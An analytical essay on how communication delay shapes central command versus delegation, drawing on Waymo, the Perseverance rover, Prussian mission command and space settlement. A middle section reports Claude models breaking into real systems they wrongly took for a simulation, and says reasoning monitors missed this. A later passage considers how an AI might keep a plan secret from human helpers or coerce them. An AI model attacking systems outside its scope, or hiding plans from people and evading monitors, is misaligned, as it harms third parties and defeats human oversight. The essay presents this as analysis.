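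Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. An AI centre could probably have answered the cars' questions faster by running more copies. Waymo instead reduced the need to ask. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark lights need not contact remote staff. A car can detect that one light is dark but not that the whole district has lost power. The centre now supplies that fact once, and each car decides how to proceed at its junction.

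### Roads where a car cannot stop and ask

Asking for help is safest when the machine can wait for an answer. A Mars rover or a car at a junction can usually wait, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. A car on a motorway therefore relies more on its own judgment, which repeatedly failed at roadworks in 2026.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of the first failures. On 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones five times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The seven cars shared their software and made much the same mistake on the same day, whereas seven human drivers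 might have made different ones.

Shared software also made the fault quicker to correct. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and had updated every one capable of driverless operation by 29 June. No trading company could have changed the habits of its factors in two weeks. The fix improved the cars' recognition of roadworks and let remote staff do more once a car had entered them.

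But the remedy did not work well enough. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

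Neither incident caused an injury or a collision. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software keeps changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about the present cars. The good record and the ban are both consistent with on-board judgment that is better than a person's on ordinary roads and worse in some unusual places.

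### When the instructions are wrong

Unlike the cars, which had a correct description of their job, the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had instructions that wrongly described their environment as a closed simulation. In September, Anthropic assessed the four incidents and found that the models had tended to discount evidence against that description.

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed its malicious package, for example, it described them as part of the simulation. The fresh copies had the same weights, so the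 difference came from the context the first copy had built up.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Its own recent work seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did.

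Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. After an internal research model's assigned target shut down automatically, the model looked for it elsewhere, mistook neighbours on the network for other contestants' targets, and broke into them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic told the model in another test that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

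An army officer with outdated orders can be in a similar position. Suppose he was told to hold a bridge against an enemy who has since made peace. He may dismiss the quiet on the other bank as a trick, especially if he has already fired on somebody. Unlike these models, he can usually send a messenger and hold his fire until the reply comes. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, and their instructions gave them no way to stop. Greater loyalty would not have helped the officer or the models, because an agent can share its principal's aims exactly and still do harm if it is wrong about the facts.

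Seymour Cash, the AI manager of Anthropic's shop, shared many of its subordinate's blind spots. But the experiment with fresh copies suggests that a second copy of a model can catch some mistakes if it looks at the evidence without the first copy's history. Anthropic also tested monitors that followed a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A centre would do better to have the checker examine the raw evidence before it reads the agent's explanation.

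### Stating the aim and leaving the means

In the nineteenth century, the Prussian army developed a way to deal with outdated orders that American and British doctrine now calls mission command. The commander states what the operation should achieve and why, sets limits, and assigns troops. The subordinate chooses how to carry it out and may depart from the letter of an order when it no longer serves the purpose.

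Purposes usually stay valid longer than instructions. In the small model, the best action changes with a variance of 1 a day. Suppose the commander's purpose changes with a variance of only 0.01 a day, and a subordinate's misunderstanding of it adds a loss of 1. After 300 days without contact, a subordinate who follows the last order loses 302, while a perfectly loyal one who follows the last statement of purpose loses 3 + 1 = 4. A fairly loyal subordinate would add about 9 to that loss by pursuing his own aims.

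Mission command has costs, and one of the best-known examples comes from the Prussians themselves. On 6 August 1870, during the war with France, General Georg von Kameke thought the French were retreating from the heights at Spicheren and attacked with a single division, but he met an entire French corps. Neighbouring commanders heard the guns and marched to help him without waiting for orders, and the French withdrew that night. But the Prussians suffered nearly 5,000 casualties, more than the French. Their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had not planned the battle, and it upset his attempt to trap the enemy.

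Kameke's attack shows the loss m from acting without knowing what the rest of the army needs, and his rescue shows how a shared doctrine can reduce it. The doctrine takes years to teach, and commanders must trust subordinates they cannot supervise and accept some failures. A single act of misplaced initiative with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic, so governments keep the decision to use them at the top.

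Using copies of an AI would avoid much of the expense of training, because a developer can train one model and copy it. Yet the four cybersecurity exercises already followed half of mission command. According to Anthropic, Claude was told what to find in each exercise but not how to find it. The prompts also set no limits on which systems it could search. An officer who knew that the purpose was to measure his skill would have seen no point in stealing from a stranger. A model needs to be given that purpose, the limits, and some permission to stop, and the experiment with reminders suggests that it may need to be given the limits more than once.

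### Helpers who are not copies

An AI needs robots or people to do physical work. If it has too few robots, it must hire, persuade or coerce people. These people have their own aims, as the agents of the chartered companies did, and they can refuse to help, inform on it or cheat it.

Companies that use AI already manage such people closely. Waymo requires its remote workers to have at least five years of clean driving records, and every three months it tests a random 45 per cent of them for drugs and alcohol. May Mobility, another driverless car company, records its remote workers' screens and keeps their phones out of reach. It searches its records for poor decisions and dismisses workers who keep making them. People run these companies, but an AI that depended on the same workers would need similar checks.

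A centrally run system may also depend on people its operator does not employ. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers and firefighters had to deal with disabled Waymo cars. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that city officials and Waymo later agreed that the company had relied too much on these responders. The officials objected that moving the cars was not the city's responsibility. The responders' employer needed them for other work, and Waymo could not command or dismiss them.

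An AI that wanted to hide its plan would have more trouble. Suppose each of its human helpers knows enough to expose the plan and has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any month. The plan would have a 55 per cent chance of staying secret for a year with five helpers, and a 9 per cent chance with twenty. The AI could divide the work so that nobody understood the whole, but people who do not know the purpose cannot use their judgment to serve it. They would need detailed orders, which would bring back the delays and the need to refer questions to the centre.

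An AI could monitor its human helpers more closely than any trading company could have afforded to, by watching every camera and reading every message. This would make theft and idleness much harder to hide. But the AI would still have to judge whether a slow repair was the worker's fault, and monitoring cannot stop a worker from resigning. Coercing people into staying would also give them a stronger reason to inform on the AI.

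Capable robots would shrink the problem more directly. Figure's Helix 02 can unload and reload a dishwasher in four minutes without help, and machines can already take over some of the judgment that people supply. Motional, a driverless car company, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote workers' interactions in 2022. After its cars learned to avoid more obstacles by themselves, the share fell to about 6 per cent. These figures do not show how far the total number of requests fell, and companies have had years of practice at this task.

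An AI can carry out some plans with almost no human help. To upload its package, Claude Mythos 5 first tried to get a phone number so that it could open an email account, then found a free email service that didn't require one. It needed no human accomplice. Running a territory is different because somebody has to repair the roads, the power lines and eventually the robots. Until robots can do all of that, the people who do it can stop work, even if every copy of the AI is loyal.

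## What the speed of light still imposes

An AI that replaced its human helpers with robots would still have to send the robots messages, and no message can travel faster than light. Places on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message sent between them by fibre takes at least 0.1 seconds, and a round trip at least 0.2.

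Real networks are slower, because cables take detours and equipment takes time to handle each message. Light in a straight fibre would cover the distance from San Francisco to the Philippines, about 11,000 kilometres, in 55 milliseconds, but Waymo's messages to its staff there typically take 250. The best links come much closer to the limit. Light in a straight fibre would make the round trip between London and New York in 56 milliseconds, and the fastest cable takes about 59.

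Engineers can reduce the minimum delay only a little. Light travels about 50 percent faster in a vacuum than in glass, which helps satellites over long distances. But even a signal that went straight through the planet at that speed would take 0.085 seconds to reach the far side and come back.

In the small model of command and delegation, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds about 0.000002 to the loss under central command, whereas the delay of sending messages by sailing ship added 300. A centre that thought at human speed and governed human affairs could ignore distance on Earth.

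### Why the Earth is larger for a faster mind

A mind that thinks S times as fast as a human experiences a wait of t seconds as S × t seconds. If S is one million, the 0.2-second round trip feels like 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.

Present AI systems are far slower than that. Each of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 13 million tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens (roughly 30 words) a second. People speak two or three words a second. By this crude measure, the agents thought roughly 12 times as fast as a person talks, and a message to the far side of the world and back would have felt to them like 2.4 seconds.

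The gap is likely to grow. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of the "time compression" that faster computing causes, Sandberg (2019) found that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed, whereas communication has already reached its limit. An AI could therefore keep getting faster at thinking while its messages took as long as ever. The table shows how fast an AI would have to think for 0.2 seconds to feel as long as the old exchanges between London and India.

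| Link between London and India | Delay | Speed of thought compared with a human's |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea cable, 1870 | half a day | 216,000 times |
| Land line, 1865 | 12.7 days | 5.5 million times |
| Steamship, at its fastest | 56 days | 24 million times |
| Sailing ship | 300 days | 130 million times |

Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*. Light is about a million times as fast as a jet, so to a mind sped up a million-fold, a signal's trip across the globe would feel about as long as the flight feels to a human passenger. Bostrom expected that very fast minds would move into the same building if they needed to talk often. With 100 metres of fibre between two of them, a round trip would take a millionth of a second, which would feel like one second. Sharing a building solves the problem for a team of researchers, but a centre cannot move all its border posts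 into one building.

### When the felt delay matters

The product S × t measures how long a wait feels to the centre, but a long wait does no harm by itself. If a regiment needs three weeks to march to a fort, a centre that thinks a million times as fast as a human still has three weeks to change the order, and it can use the 2.3 days of felt time between question and answer to think about other forts. The delay causes a loss only if the situation at the fort changes before the order arrives.

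Rivals in financial markets do move that fast. Trading firms have built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass, which saves a few milliseconds on each round trip. Those milliseconds are worth money only because other firms' computers react just as quickly. Two AIs fighting over a computer network would be in much the same position. If both thought a thousand times as fast as people, and a copy of one asked a centre on the far side of the world for orders, its opponent would have what felt like more than three minutes to act before the reply arrived.

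The small model can represent such a contest if s² measures how much conditions change in one day of the AI's own time. With s² = 1, the centre should stop commanding the fairly loyal agent (b² = 9) when the felt delay exceeds seven days, which happens at about three million times human speed. A perfectly loyal copy that loses m = 4 by not knowing what the other posts are doing should start deciding for itself when the felt delay exceeds two days, at about 860,000 times human speed. Below those speeds, central command over the whole Earth does better even against an equally fast rival.

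Some work also needs many exchanges in sequence. For example, when two copies negotiate a plan, each proposal may depend on the last reply. However fast the copies run, a thousand round trips between opposite sides of the Earth take at least 200 seconds.

### From the Moon to the nearest star

Beyond the Earth, the delay is too large to ignore even for a mind that thinks at human speed. The last column of the table is for a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast.

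| Destination | One-way light time | Round trip | Round trip as felt at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 days |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |

By this measure, Mars is much closer to Earth than India was to London in 1870, when a telegram took six hours. With s² = 1 a day, the longest round trip to Mars adds only 0.03 to the loss, so a governor on Mars who dealt with human business could take orders from Earth. A vehicle there would be harder to steer from Earth, because the view ahead changes every few metres.

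### How Earth and a Mars rover divide the work

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has directed the Perseverance rover on Mars since February 2021. On 10 December 2025 the rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If it had stopped every ten metres to send a picture to Earth and wait 40 minutes for an answer, the waiting alone would have taken about 16 hours.

The engineers therefore plan the route in advance. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that human planners study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark zones that the rover must not enter. The rover photographs the ground as it drives, maps the hazards and chooses its own path around them.

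On 11 October 2026 Perseverance set the record for the longest distance driven on another world, 45.22 kilometres. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) reports that it used its self-driving system for about 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The figure depends on what counts as self-driving. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives a share of over 90 per cent, but reports that the rover drove 75 per cent of the distance in the standard mode, in which it steers around obstacles by itself. For another 23 per cent it followed a path sent from Earth.

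JPL has gradually handed other decisions to the rover too. At first the ground team fixed the time of every activity. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that has rescheduled activities on the spot since 5 October 2023, taking account of how long each one takes. The rover now spends much less time idle.

Until 2026 the rover also relied on people on Earth to tell it where it was. It estimated its position by tracking features in its pictures, but small errors added up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. When it could no longer rule out a nearby hazard, it stopped and waited. Experts on Earth then matched its pictures to maps made from orbit and sent back its location, which could take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The signals' travel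 time accounted for at most 45 minutes of this, and the rest came from the schedule of contacts and the work on Earth, much as boards and fresh references had lengthened Dalhousie's correspondence. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to match the pictures itself in about two minutes, finding its location to within 25 centimetres.

A lack of local knowledge still causes trouble. In autumn 2024 the planners chose a route up the rim of Jezero Crater that looked easy, because the slope was moderate and the soil resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was so loose that many drives ended early, and the planners had to find firmer ground to the north. Near the top, the ground had too few features for the rover to track, and its safety software halted two drives. For the next drive the planners switched off that safeguard and required only one successful check every 20 metres,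 because they knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels had slipped all that way. This gave the rover more discretion, within a limit based on how much harm a mistake could do.

### The drives that an AI planned

The first AI-planned drives on another planet, on 8 and 10 December 2025, covered 210 and 246 metres. JPL's engineers gave Anthropic's Claude orbital images, slope data, and what they had learned from years of driving the rover. Claude set the waypoints and wrote the commands, then criticised and revised its own route. The engineers checked the plan in a simulation with more than 500,000 variables before sending it.

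Claude did this work on Earth, so it took over part of the centre's job and left the rover to decide as much for itself as before. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers estimate such help will halve the time they spend planning routes. That would shorten the centre's part of the delay, but a signal would still take as long to reach Mars. The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. They made one because images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed more clearly the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Claude made the mistake because it lacked local knowledge, and a more intelligent planner with the same orbital images might have lacked it too.

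Perseverance is easy to trust because it has very little scope to pursue its own aims, and engineers on Earth can check its behavior daily and replace its software. A settlement around another star would have far more freedom and much less supervision.

### Governing across light years

In the small model, commanding a post at the nearest star would lose about 3,100, because conditions would keep changing for the eight and a half years between sending a report and receiving the reply. Leaving even the very disloyal governor (b² = 400) alone would lose less. With a 300-day delay the centre still did better to command him, but beyond about half a light year it should delegate even to him. Its loss then depends almost entirely on whether the people or machines at the far end still share its goals.

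Torres (2018) concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common ruler live in constant fear of one another and have reason to strike first. Torres expects settlers in different places to become different species, with their own politics and religions, and argues that no central power could detect threats and respond to them in time to keep the peace. If a colony ten light years away rebelled, the centre would hear of it ten years later, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another hundred years to get there.

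The astronomer Milan Cirkovic thinks this argument treats very different distances alike. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), he calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial. He compares delays of years or decades among nearby stars to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would bring about even some of what Torres fears.

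The comparison with empires seems to understate the problem. In the age of sail, a reply from India took a year or two, and a reply from the nearest star would take at least four times as long. Officials who lived longer could read the answers to their own letters, but those answers would be just as out of date. If the officials were fast AIs, far more might have happened in the meantime.

Cirkovic accepts that settlers would diverge, calling that premise "rather indisputable", but denies that difference must lead to war. He thinks aggression comes largely from biological evolution, which later minds may leave behind. An attacker would also have to cross an enormous distance to fight defenders who were already in place and could destroy whatever it had come to seize, while billions of other stars were undefended. But his case for peace offers little help to a centre that wants obedience,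 since settlements may leave one another alone because they have become independent.

### Whether loyalty can hold without communication

Shulman had earlier proposed resetting AI copies to keep them loyal. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that distant settlements need not diverge at all, and that AI institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They also assume that AI can do any task a person can, that its makers have learned to give it the goals they intend, and that no rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution.

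Their first step is to store the original goals without damage. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage before the next check, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about three times in 10,000. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about one in two billion. Perseverance already uses a simple version. It calculates its position on a processor designed for smartphones, whose memory has developed faults on Mars. It therefore runs the calculation more than once and accepts an answer only if two runs agree. On 2 February 2026 the first run failed and the next two matched.

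Repetition works only when errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep copies in many places, eventually around several stars.

The second step is to apply old goals to new situations. Written instructions do this badly, as Rutherford Alcock found at Shimonoseki. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead. When a hard case arose, the settlement would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling, so it would not have to write home to its equivalent of Lord Russell. It could also start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders. If their rulings disagreed, the settlement would know that the explanation had influenced the result.

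This is a much better substitute for communication than any empire had. At the rate of drift assumed earlier for a working copy, b² would grow by about 155 during one round trip to the nearest star, so corrections from home would arrive far too late. A local original could correct the drift within days.

However, error correction protects only the stored data. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI whose goals were bound up with the rest of its thinking could process everything correctly and still change its goals as it learned. A goal can also become unclear. For example, an instruction to preserve democracy does not specify how many votes a citizen has after making a thousand copies of itself. Two intact originals that learned of such copying in different settlements might rule differently, and neither could consult the other in time. An institution could avoid such questions by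 forbidding the research that raises them, but a settlement around an unfamiliar star would have trouble avoiding new situations.

Finnveden and colleagues speculate that an institution with a very complicated goal would favour a central source to interpret that goal, as far as the speed of light allowed, because separate interpreters might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. For settlements too far apart to consult one another, they suggest agreeing in advance on a procedure for settling any differences if the settlements met again. This would work if both sides still had the procedure and were willing to obey the result, which again requires them to have stayed loyal.

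Torres and Cirkovic expect separation to produce differences, whereas Finnveden and colleagues think good enough engineering could prevent them. History offers little evidence for the latter view, because no past government could store its founders' minds or restart its officials. Finnveden and colleagues say goals can be stored reliably, but they are less certain about keeping working systems loyal, and they do not claim to have found every possible source of drift.

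To have a 99 per cent chance that none of 1,000 settlements abandons the original goals in a million years, the builders would have to keep each settlement's risk of doing so to about one in 100 billion a year. The statistical method that required 299 trials to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate would require about 300 billion simulated years without a failure. Fast computers might eventually run that many, but the simulations would contain only situations that a person or an AI had thought to include. A centre that wanted to hold ten settlements for a century could accept a risk of about one in 100,000 a year for each, which would take about 300,000 simulated years to establish.

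If a settlement did turn disloyal, the centre might be unable to recover it. The advantages that Cirkovic attributes to defenders would protect rebels as well as peaceful neighbours. If attackers had the advantage instead, the centre could punish a rebellion, but the rebels could also attack the centre. The centre might have no warning until their ships were already on the way.
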